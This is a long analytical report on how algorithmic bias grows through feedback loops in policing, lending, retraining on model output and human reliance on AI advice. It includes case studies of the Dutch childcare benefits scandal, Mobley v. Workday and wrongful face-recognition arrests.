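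In 2018 Brantingham and colleagues reported a randomised trial in Los Angeles that compared days when officers used the software's maps with days when they used maps drawn by police analysts. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. This is evidence against a large immediate effect, but the analysts also relied on police records, and a trial of this kind would probably miss a gradual change.

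The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, another police technology company, took over some of its staff and patents.

### Applicants who never get a chance

A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. This is called the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases have a known outcome, or label. Ensign and colleagues point out that employers likewise see how people perform only if they hire them, and that courts learn about reoffending only from prisoners who were released.

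Suppose a lender breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay. It makes 10 loans in a neighbourhood where the true repayment rate is 90%, but by bad luck only 7 borrowers repay. The lender stops lending there, so its record stays at 7 out of 10. If instead the true rate were 70% and 9 of the first 10 borrowers had repaid, the lender would keep lending until it saw enough defaults to correct its estimate. This problem is called selective labels, because the lender records outcomes only for the people it approves. It leaves uncorrected the overly pessimistic estimates that exclude people.

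Occasional exploration can correct such a belief. If the lender randomly approves 1 in 20 of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, then 50 of the next 1,000 get loans, and about 45 repay if the true repayment rate is 90%. The record becomes 52 out of 60, or 87%, and the lender starts lending there again. Suppose each repaid loan earns $1 and each default costs $4, so the lender breaks even at 80%. The 50 random loans lose about $25 if the true rate is 70%, whereas refusing all 1,000 applicants gives up about $500 if it is 90%.

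The lender has to choose at random which refused applicants receive loans. If loan officers pick the ones who look most promising, the lender learns little about the others. When the lender trains a model on these loans together with its ordinary ones, it should count each of these loans 20 times, for the same reason that rare patrols need extra weight.

Exploration is also too weak a remedy when refusals make the prediction come true. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, give the example of American housing maps from the 1930s, which gave low ratings to neighbourhoods where Black and Jewish people lived. Governments and banks probably used the maps to decide where to lend, which fed segregation and kept Black home ownership low, and a few random loans would not have reversed these effects.

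### Models trained on model output

Developers who train a language model on web text now also train it on text that earlier models wrote. How a bias changes over repeated rounds depends largely on how closely each model reproduces its training data. In the earlier invented example, "he" followed "The engineer said that" 70% of the time in human text. Suppose each model writes the training text for the next. The table shows how often successive models write "he".

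| Sampling temperature | Later training text | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All from the previous model | 84% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | Half from people | 84% | 92% | 95% |
| 1 | All from the previous model | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | All from the previous model | 60% | 55% | 53% |

When each model trains on text from the previous one, bias grows if the models give the more common answer more often than it appears in their training data. Bias stays level on average if they reproduce the proportions in that data, and fades if they make the proportions more even. If people write half of the training text, the share of the more common answer stops rising at about 96%.

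Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a general limit. In each round, people add $m$ examples and the current model adds $k$. Suppose that a model's bias exceeds that of its training data by at most $\delta$. If the human data have bias $b_0$, and the training data eventually settle at $b$, then in the worst case

$$b=\frac{m\,b_0+k\,(b+\delta)}{m+k}\quad\Rightarrow\quad b+\delta=b_0+\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

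The model's bias can therefore exceed the bias in the human data by up to $2\delta$ when half the new examples come from people, by up to $5\delta$ when a fifth do, and without limit when none do.

Taori and Hashimoto tested this feedback loop on a set of images, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. They also used imSitu photographs of activities in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model predicted women 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of new labels, and to 95% when it supplied half. Amplification in training the first model therefore added about 20 points, and the loop added another 5 to 7.

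### Whether the bias keeps growing

Experiments with language models have produced mixed results on how often repeated retraining makes a bias worse. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then had it complete biographies from their opening words, trained it on the results, and repeated this for five rounds. Their main measure of bias averages the squared differences between men and women in how often the model identifies a profession correctly. It rose from 13.18 to 19.38, and had already reached 15.84 after one round. The model's score on a general knowledge test had barely changed by then, so a routine quality check would not have revealed the problem.

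When the model instead wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples, the measure rose to 18.82 and then fell to 13.45. The fall was hardly an improvement, because the model was also getting worse at identifying professions. In a variant where each round restarted from an earlier version of the model, the measure jumped in the first round and then mostly stayed between 16 and 20.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found that growth was much rarer. They gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or flattery, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. When that output consisted of documents, the trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs. In the other runs it mostly persisted or faded, and where it did grow, the text usually became less coherent. This result counts against a general rule that any trait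 entering the loop will grow. It does not contradict the result of Proskurina and colleagues, because the traits tested were not biases against groups.

The exception was preference training, the usual method of alignment. Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained a model to prefer its own recent answers to those of the original model. The traits grew reliably when each round continued from the last, and mostly stopped growing when each round restarted from the original. Copying gives a model a fixed target, whereas preference training keeps pushing it in the same direction. A company that keeps updating one model on users' preferences would therefore be at more risk of amplifying such traits than one that restarts from the original each time.

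Keeping some human-written data in the training set does not always stop a bias from growing. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on American political news in which GPT-2 leaned further to the right with each round of training on its own output. Three countermeasures, including keeping some of the original articles, failed to stop the drift, even when they prevented the text from deteriorating. This is consistent with Taori and Hashimoto's limit, which allows a bias to grow to ten times $\delta$ if only a tenth of new data comes from people.

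Wyllie and colleagues found that the effects of a loop can also be hard to detect. They trained a chain of 40 models to classify coloured digits, each on labels from the one before, and accuracy fell by 10–15%. But when they checked each model against its predecessor's labels, accuracy appeared to be nearly 100% and the gap between groups nearly zero. Developers therefore need a set of human-labelled examples that never enters the loop. Mixing in real data slowed the decline. Balancing each training batch as evenly as possible across every combination of group and label reduced the gaps on most of the datasets. It did not reduce them on one with seven racial categories, where the image generator produced too few usable faces from most of the groups.

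### Bias passed between models

Bias can also change when one model's output becomes another's input, even without retraining. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used one model to describe photographs and another to generate new pictures from the descriptions. Among happy faces in one collection, the share of women rose from 59% to 92% after one pass, and the share of Asian people fell from 16% to 0.7%.

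The descriptions rarely mentioned gender or ethnicity and usually used only the word "person", so the image generator supplied those details. The results did not always follow the stereotype, as women's share in photographs of sport rose from 9% to 20%. Further passes changed the pictures little, which suggests that most of the shift comes from what the first description leaves out. Some of the shift may be measurement error, because the model that wrote the descriptions also classified the gender, age and ethnicity of the people in the new pictures.

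## How people take over a system's bias

Many organisations have a person review a system's recommendations, hoping to catch the biased ones. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure that only 21% of companies reject job applicants without human review. This safeguard depends on reviewers recognising biased recommendations, and on their own judgment not drifting towards the system's.

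### A slight tendency, exaggerated and passed on

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced how a small human bias passed into a model and then to other people. They showed 50 people 100 groups of 12 faces, one group at a time for half a second, and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time, mostly because the tendency was stronger in the first quarter of the task before it faded.

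The researchers trained an image network on those 5,000 answers. On 300 new groups, again half of them sad, it answered "more sad" 65.3% of the time. This looks like the majority guessing described earlier, because the participants' answers were right only 63% of the time and gave the network weak evidence. When the researchers used correct labels but switched 3% of them to "more sad", the network reproduced the 3-point excess without enlarging it. When they used random labels with the same excess, it answered "more sad" every time.

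In the last stage, 50 new people first did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more groups, and for each one they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases where the network disagreed. Their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, also shifted toward "more sad", from 50.7% in the first 50 trials to 61.4% in the last 50.

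For comparison, another 50 people studied the original participants' answers, as the network had, and then judged new groups. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the original participants. Glickman and Sharot showed these people's answers to 50 more participants. They also misled two other groups of 50 participants about where the answers came from.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
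|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | Network | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

How often people switched depended largely on what they believed the source was. The drift in their own judgment depended on both that belief and the answers themselves. The network's answers were more skewed than the people's, so the experiment does not show that people learn more from a machine than from an equally biased person. Nobody trained a second network on the shifted answers, so the "feedback loop" of the title runs only once, from people to model and back to people.

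A second experiment used a social stereotype. The image generator Stable Diffusion produced white men 85% of the time when asked for pictures of a financial manager. Participants chose which of six people, of different races and sexes, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before viewing the generated pictures for 1.5 seconds at a time, and 38.2% of the time afterward. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The experiment involved 100 people in all and did not test how long the effect lasted.

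People may not notice a biased system's influence on them. In a third task, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right, with help from several programs. An accurate program made their estimates more accurate, and one that guessed about 25 percentage points too high pushed their estimates up. The researchers measured equal influence from the two programs, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

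### Screening applicants with biased advice

Wilson and colleagues tested the same problem in hiring, with 528 people who made 1,526 usable decisions about 16 occupations. Participants had four minutes to pick three of five applicants for interview. Two applicants were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, all four with similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so participants who rejected that applicant had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

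The researchers simulated the advice. For moderate bias, they copied or reversed the average preferences of three real language models. For severe bias, they recommended every applicant from one group and none from the other. The table gives their estimates of how often people favoured the white applicants.

| Advice | Share of advice favouring white applicants | Decisions favouring them, high-status jobs | Decisions favouring them, low-status jobs |
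|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate, for white applicants | about 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate, against them | about 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Severe, for white applicants | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Severe, against them | 0% | 9% | 14% |

People followed moderate bias in both directions almost exactly. Marin-Llobet and colleagues rely on this experiment for their claim that models pass bias to users, and write that participants "pushed back only when the bias was extreme and unmistakable". The last two rows are weak evidence that participants pushed back. If a fifth of them had ignored the advice and chosen at random, the 100% would have become 90% even if nobody had recognised a bias.

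Among people who called the recommendations unimportant, severely biased advice moved decisions by an average of only 4 points when it matched racial stereotypes about jobs, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. Although the analysis was exploratory, it suggests that people discount familiar prejudices but fail to notice unfamiliar ones. That would be a problem with recent models, some of which favour historically disfavoured groups.

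Wilson and colleagues tried only one measure to reduce the bias, an implicit association test on race and status, which half the participants took before the screening task and half after it. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% among those who took the test first. The paper's own evidence is weaker, because the order of the tasks had a significant effect overall but not in any individual comparison, and people's test scores did not predict their choices. In the university's announcement, Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, said she did not want to put all the responsibility on users, because developers know the risks and need to reduce the bias in their systems.

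### Errors that remain after the aid is gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, found that removing a biased system often did not restore people's judgment, which suggests that they had not merely been deferring to it. Their participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated assistant gave correct advice on every kind of sample except those with 40% dark cells and 60% light, on which it was always wrong. The table shows how often people misclassified those samples in two of the experiments, with about 100 people in each group.

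| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: assistant, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: assistant, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then assistant | 7% | 37% |

The last row shows that people who had just done the task well on their own began making the assistant's mistakes as soon as it appeared, so practice did not protect them. In Experiment 3, 81% of participants noticed that the assistant made errors. The assistant's influence also spread to new cases. In Experiment 2, when a sample had equal numbers of dark and light cells, participants who had used the assistant gave the answer consistent with its error 58% of the time, compared with 43% for those who had not.

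In Vicente and Matute's study, the assistant made a consistent mistake about images that involved no social group, and people were tested right after using it. Prejudice might spread less easily than this kind of mistake, because people are on guard against it, or more easily, because they can't check a judgment about an applicant by counting cells, as they could with the images.

### Warnings, feedback and explanations

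Telling people that an AI makes errors helps somewhat. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, repeated the tissue task with 175 students. Students who were told that 20% of the assistant's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the samples on which it was always wrong. The error rate was 20% among students told that 80% of its recommendations were correct, and 29% among those told neither. Only the difference between the first and last groups was significant, and only in the later part of the assisted phase. A general warning worked in a second experiment, but in a third, warned people still made more errors than people with no assistant.

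The students who received no figure estimated the assistant's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, and still followed it the most. A reviewer who knows how often a system is wrong still doesn't know which recommendations to reject. A reviewer who spots the pattern in its errors may do better. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on advice favouring German or Turkish candidates once they noticed its bias.

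Another approach is to correct the reviewer's bias. In *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People*, Yang, Yamashita and colleagues (2024) tested this with 99 people who were prone to bias when judging others' income or credit risk. Their program fitted a model to each person's judgments, trained a second model to judge two groups, such as men and women, favourably at equal rates, and used the difference to tell the person which judgments to change. A comparison group saw only figures on their own judgments, such as the percentages of men and women they had rated high-risk. The guidance made people reflect more on their criteria, but it reduced bias no more than the figures did. An organisation could therefore start with the figures, which are much cheaper to produce.

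Yang and colleagues also describe a programme at a large company that combined implicit association tests with lectures. Employees' attitudes improved, but they did not select more women as mentors or top employees. This is another reason to doubt that the test alone would change hiring.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of explaining a system's bias to people as they made decisions. Forty-eight Americans, none of them experts, decided whether to grant parole. The researchers altered real criminal records so that Black and white candidates had the same histories. Participants decided alone, with simulated advice, and with advice plus a chart of the system's supposed ethnic bias. The advice was right half the time for every group, and the researchers generated the charts from random numbers.

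The researchers calculated the gap between each person's accuracy for Black and white candidates, ignoring its direction. People made more decisions in some conditions than in others, and even an unbiased person's gap shrinks as the decisions increase, because chance affects the result less. With only four candidates of each race, one mistake changes the accuracy for that race by 25 points. The last column below shows the average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, which is about how accurate the participants were in every condition.

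| Condition | Decisions per person | Reported gap | Gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | about 27 points |
| With advice | 16 | 16.7 points | about 20 points |
| With advice and chart | 32 | 11.1 points | about 14 points |

Daish and colleagues write that a simulation before the study showed that the unequal numbers did not matter. But the reported decline is so close to the one expected from chance that it is poor evidence of the charts reducing bias. Participants agreed with the advice 59% of the time without the chart and 57% with it, which was not a significant change. However, the share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% alone to 63% with the chart. The researchers could not explain why people did better with charts that contained no useful information.

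### Professional reviewers

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers, and professionals may behave differently. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and found that they were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the professionals, unlike Wilson's volunteers, largely ignored the system's advice. But ignoring advice does not remove the professionals' own prejudices. The fair system reduced gender bias without eliminating it (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

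Some arithmetic shows how these results fit together. Suppose that reviewers follow a system in a share $f$ of cases, whether or not its advice is biased, and otherwise use their own judgment. If the system's gap between two groups is $s$ and the reviewers' own gap is $h$, the final gap is

$$f s+(1-f)h$$

With $f=0.3$ and $h=10$ points, a system with a gap of 20 points leads to a final gap of 13, and a fair system leads to a gap of 7. Review reduces the first system's gap even though the reviewers cannot recognise its bias. Yang and colleagues cite research on child welfare screening in which staff who used a model's output selectively produced smaller racial differences than the model alone. This is evidence in favour of human review, but it does not show that the staff spotted the biased cases. They may have been less biased than the model and sometimes overruled it.

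Other evidence suggests that expertise offers limited protection. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Adam and colleagues in which biased advice strongly influenced both experts and non-experts deciding how to respond to mental health emergencies. They also cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed their decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

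Laboratory tasks can establish that biased advice causes biased decisions, because researchers assign the advice at random and know the right answers. But they cannot measure how often this happens at work. The main applicants in Wilson's study were equally good, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a weaker candidate. A recruiter who sees a clearly stronger candidate may overrule the advice more often. Recruiters may also have less time than the participants did, and may use the same system for years.

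Participants in the experiment also had little chance to detect the bias, since each saw only one moderately biased list and one severely biased one. Someone checking a system that favours white applicants in 74% of cases would need to tally about 35 cases to have an 80% chance of showing that the preference was not luck. Reviewers who judge one case at a time and keep no tally are unlikely to notice the bias, however careful they are.

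## How biased systems harmed people in benefits, hiring and policing

A score harms people only when an official, a recruiter or a police officer acts on it. Dutch officials imposed ruinous debts on people they suspected of fraud, and police in several American cities arrested people because of facial recognition matches. In the lawsuit against Workday, a company that sells recruitment software, the two sides still dispute whether the software harmed anyone.

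### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for about 583,000 households. The benefits office, a branch of the tax administration, pays first and checks later, which leaves it open to fraud. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, by the country's data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the office focused increasingly on fighting fraud from 2011, partly because of political choices. Pressure to do so grew after a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names.

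In 2013 the office adopted a self-learning model that used dozens of indicators to estimate the risk that an application contained an error. Staff then checked the riskiest applications by hand. The model influenced whom the office investigated, but it did not decide who had committed fraud or how much they owed.

One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. According to the authority's fining decision, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the office used it from at least March 2016 to October 2018. Combined with other indicators, it made non-Dutch applicants more likely to be checked manually. People with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch.

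The finance minister told the authority that the office had added the indicator because of the results of earlier checks. If inspectors had already been checking foreigners more often, those results could reflect the same kind of feedback loop as in police patrols.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the indicator discriminated by nationality without an objective justification. Nationality does affect eligibility, because foreigners can claim the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully, but the authority found that the office could have selected applications in a less intrusive way. The minister accepted these findings. The authority imposed fines of €2.75 million, which also covered two other misuses of nationality data.

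Amnesty International goes further and calls the use of the indicator racial profiling, according to Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). But the model was only partly to blame for the false accusations. Officials investigating organised fraud also looked up applicants' nationalities themselves, which the authority found discriminatory too. In one early investigation, they stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used the same childminding agency. Amnesty's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) therefore blames the model too much when it says that the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers "as a result" of the system.

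The office could do serious damage without the model. In 2012, a year before the model came into use, the office demanded more than €100,000 from one mother, Chermaine Leysner. According to Heikkila, the ordeal lasted nine years. The stress of the bill and of her mother's cancer led to depression and burnout, and she separated from her children's father.

Debts grew so large because the office applied an all-or-nothing rule. For example, a family's childcare might cost €10,000 a year, of which the state pays 80% and the parents owe the remaining €2,000, but the parents have proof of only €1,500 in payments. Under a proportionate rule, the office would recognise €9,500 of costs, reduce the benefit from €8,000 to €7,600 and reclaim €400. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it reclaimed the full €8,000.

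The all-or-nothing rule also magnified the effect of unequal selection. Suppose foreign families with this shortfall have a 10% chance of being checked, and Dutch families with the same shortfall have a 5% chance. The average foreign family then loses €20 more than the average Dutch family under the proportionate rule, and €400 more under the all-or-nothing rule. The all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined families if the model had been fair, though the harm would have been spread more evenly between the two groups.

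Several institutions could have stopped this earlier. The National Ombudsman called the office's approach disproportionately harsh in 2017, but the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Officials refused payment plans to parents they had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), criticised ministers, parliament, the tax administration and the courts. The government resigned on 15 January 2021. By the end of 2023, nearly 70,000 parents had applied for compensation, although not all of them were victims.

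Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the machine learning model that Rotterdam used to score welfare recipients for risk. After running experiments on the model, the group concluded that it systematically cast suspicion on vulnerable people. Some of the people it flagged had lost their benefits because of small errors.

In Denmark, an algorithm called "Model Abroad" relied partly on nationality to look for people who had left the country while still receiving benefits. Fortune (2024) reported Amnesty's finding that 90% of the cases it opened turned out not to involve fraud. The false positive rate is a different measure, the share of honest claimants who are wrongly flagged. If the model flagged 200 of 10,000 people, 180 of them wrongly, and 9,900 of the 10,000 were honest, that rate would be 1.8%. The 90% figure alone also doesn't show discrimination. Comparing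 error rates for Danish and foreign claimants would show whether one group bore more of the mistakes, although Amnesty argues that using citizenship is discriminatory whatever the rates.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He sued Workday in February 2023, saying he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and been turned down for all of them. One rejection was for a job at Hewlett Packard that closely matched the work he already did there as a contractor. Another arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

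The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its software on data about employers' current staff, which could reproduce past preferences, much as Amazon's experiment may have done. Workday disputes this, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) uses Workday's court filings to describe the three features the case now concerns. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting and gives the employer a rating such as "strong" or "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch finds past applicants who might suit a new opening. Each employer chooses which features to switch on.

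Workday argued that employment discrimination law did not cover it because it only supplied software. In a 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed. The federal laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can be an agent if an employer hands it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers did this with Workday.

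Many software companies would not count as agents under this definition. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet software is not an agent, because the software plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

Lin tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they could not have intended to discriminate. If the law did not apply to the vendor, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

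The judge dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, because knowing about a harmful effect is not the same as intending it. She let Mobley pursue a claim of disparate impact, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule or system disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent. He will have to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity.

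At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Lin thought that more than 100 rejections, from employers in many industries, made a disparity plausible. As statistical evidence, the rejections are weak. The plaintiffs say, citing a Workday witness, that people submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance, independently of the others, the probability of 100 failures in a row would be

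$$(1-0.076)^{100}\approx 0.0004$$

or about 1 in 2,700. But among a million people who each applied 100 times, nearly 400 would fail every time without any discrimination. Applications from the same person are not independent either, since a weakness in a résumé counts against all of them. To show discrimination, the plaintiffs need to compare how the software treats similarly qualified applicants from different groups.

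In May 2025 Lin let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that this early step requires little more than plausible allegations, and that its only effect is to notify possible members of the case. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

The plaintiffs won most of the rulings that followed in 2026. In March, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate impact claims (HR Dive, 2026). In June, she allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly develops and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She also let one plaintiff argue that hiring software can use employment gaps from medical leave as a proxy for illness, but dismissed another plaintiff's newly added race claim, according to *California Federal Court Grants In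 Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood). *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reported in July that Lin had refused to let Workday appeal on the age question while the case continued.

None of these rulings found that Workday's software discriminates. The plaintiffs did not ask Lin to certify a class action until 14 September, and she has not yet decided, although ITPro's "The claims in the suit are false" reported that a judge had approved one.

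On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that there is no evidence its features scored most of the 15,000 people. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If that is accurate, the plaintiffs have a serious gap in their evidence for the age claim, which is the one most people joined.

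Another of Workday's arguments is less persuasive. The company says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. But most job applications fail, so applicants would mostly report rejection or silence from both groups even if the features discriminated. A better test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants with a feature on and off. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

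Workday calls the claims false. In *Trust by Design*, it writes that employers make the hiring decisions and that its recruiting tools are neither trained on protected characteristics nor designed to identify them. The tools could still use proxies for those characteristics. Mobley's résumé lists a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, and his graduation year of 1995, which together indicate his race, his sex and roughly his age. The plaintiffs would have to prove that Workday's tools use that information.

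If the tools do discriminate, employers could have switched them off or compared scores between groups of their own applicants. But a small employer would have too few applicants to detect a modest difference. Workday could test its tools across many customers if it had the applicants' ages and other characteristics.

### Wrongful arrests after a face match

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police ran a still from the security video through face-recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. Detroit police put it in a line-up of six photographs, which they showed to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft in person. She picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

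The state police had marked their report as an investigative lead only, not grounds for an arrest. The line-up appeared to confirm the match, but it was not independent evidence, because the software had searched a large database for someone who looked like the thief. Suppose detectives run 100 searches, and the photograph they pursue shows the culprit in 50 of them. Witnesses pick the culprit 70% of the time, so they correctly identify 35 people. The table shows how many innocent people they would also pick in the other 50 line-ups.

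| Innocent person in the line-up | Chance that the witness picks them | Wrong identifications | Share of all identifications that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles the culprit no more than anyone else | 10% | 5 | 12.5% |
| Chosen by software for a close resemblance | 50% | 25 | 42% |

The percentages are invented, but the problem applies generally. When police find a suspect through face-matching software, a line-up is a much weaker check than when they find the suspect another way, because a resemblance that causes a false match can also cause the witness to pick the wrong person.

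Police could often have avoided wrongful arrests based on face matches by doing ordinary detective work. Detroit police charged Michael Oliver in 2019 over a snatched phone, although he had visible tattoos on his arms and the man in the video did not. In 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking whose victim had not described a pregnant woman. Randal Reid spent six days in a Georgia jail in 2022 over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. In January 2025 The Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face matches, and found that police had commonly skipped basic steps such as checking alibis.

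These matches were certainly wrong, but it is much less clear how often such arrests happen, because most known cases came to light through lawsuits or journalists. Most of the people arrested in those cases are Black. NIST found higher rates of false matches for some groups, which could help explain this, but so could the make-up of police photograph databases and differences in whom police search for. A single case can't show how much each of these contributed.

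Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to change its procedures. Its police may no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They need independent evidence linking a matched person to the crime before they put that person in a line-up, a rule that would have stopped the case against Williams at the line-up stage. The city also agreed to teach officers that the technology makes more errors with people of colour, and to review the cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

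British officials have measured group differences directly. The National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, tested the software that police use to search a national database of custody photographs. It calculated how often a search for someone who was not in the database nevertheless returned a possible match. In results published in December 2025, at one of the lower threshold settings, the rates were:

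| Group | False positive rate per search |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The last figure is probably the one that CaraComp linked to face matching on officers' phones. The rate for Black men is ten times the rate for white people, but women account for most of the excess among Black people, which a comparison by race alone would hide. In 2023 the laboratory also tested the live face recognition used by London's Metropolitan Police, and found no significant difference by race or sex at the stricter settings it recommended. Results for one police system are therefore a poor guide to another, or even to the same system at a different threshold.

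### Scale, secrecy and missing checks

A prejudiced recruiter affects one employer's applicants, but more than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports Workday's statement that employers using its tools rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period covered by the age claim. This figure indicates how many people a flaw could reach, not how many the software harmed. Large numbers also make small differences between groups easier to detect, if someone has the records to compare them.

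The people affected usually lack those records. A rejected applicant does not normally see the grade the employer received, and a parent in the Netherlands could not see the risk score behind a check. Even the Dutch regulator had trouble finding out whether the benefits office was using nationality to choose whom to check. It received a tip in April 2017 that the office was doing so, but in July the tax administration told it that nationality was not a selection criterion. The head of the benefits office did not concede until April 2019 that the administration's answers had been wrong or incomplete. The regulator's chair later said that the tax administration had misled it several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*. By then the office had removed the indicator.

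An appeal is of little use to someone who does not know what to challenge. Dutch parents could go to court, but a judge who accepted the all-or-nothing rule could uphold a debt without considering why the office had picked that family. Mobley could not see how the software had treated him, so his complaint relied heavily on the number and timing of his rejections. Williams could show that he was not the man in the video, but only after his arrest.

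The argument for data-ethics staff would be stronger if nobody had been responsible for looking for group differences in any of these cases. That description fits the Dutch benefits office best. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that organisations need to be aware that their use of personal data can discriminate unintentionally. The Commission for Racial Equality drew much the same lesson from St George's.

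It does not fit Workday, which has a Chief Responsible AI Officer and an advisory board that reviews new features. An outside audit of Spotlight, commissioned by Workday, found no evidence of disparate impact. According to Workday's summary, *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*, the audit covered only applicants to Workday itself, for five types of job in the New York area over six months. The summary mentions data on gender and race, but not on age or disability. The audit is therefore some evidence in Workday's favour on gender and race, two of the disputed characteristics, but almost none on the age claim.

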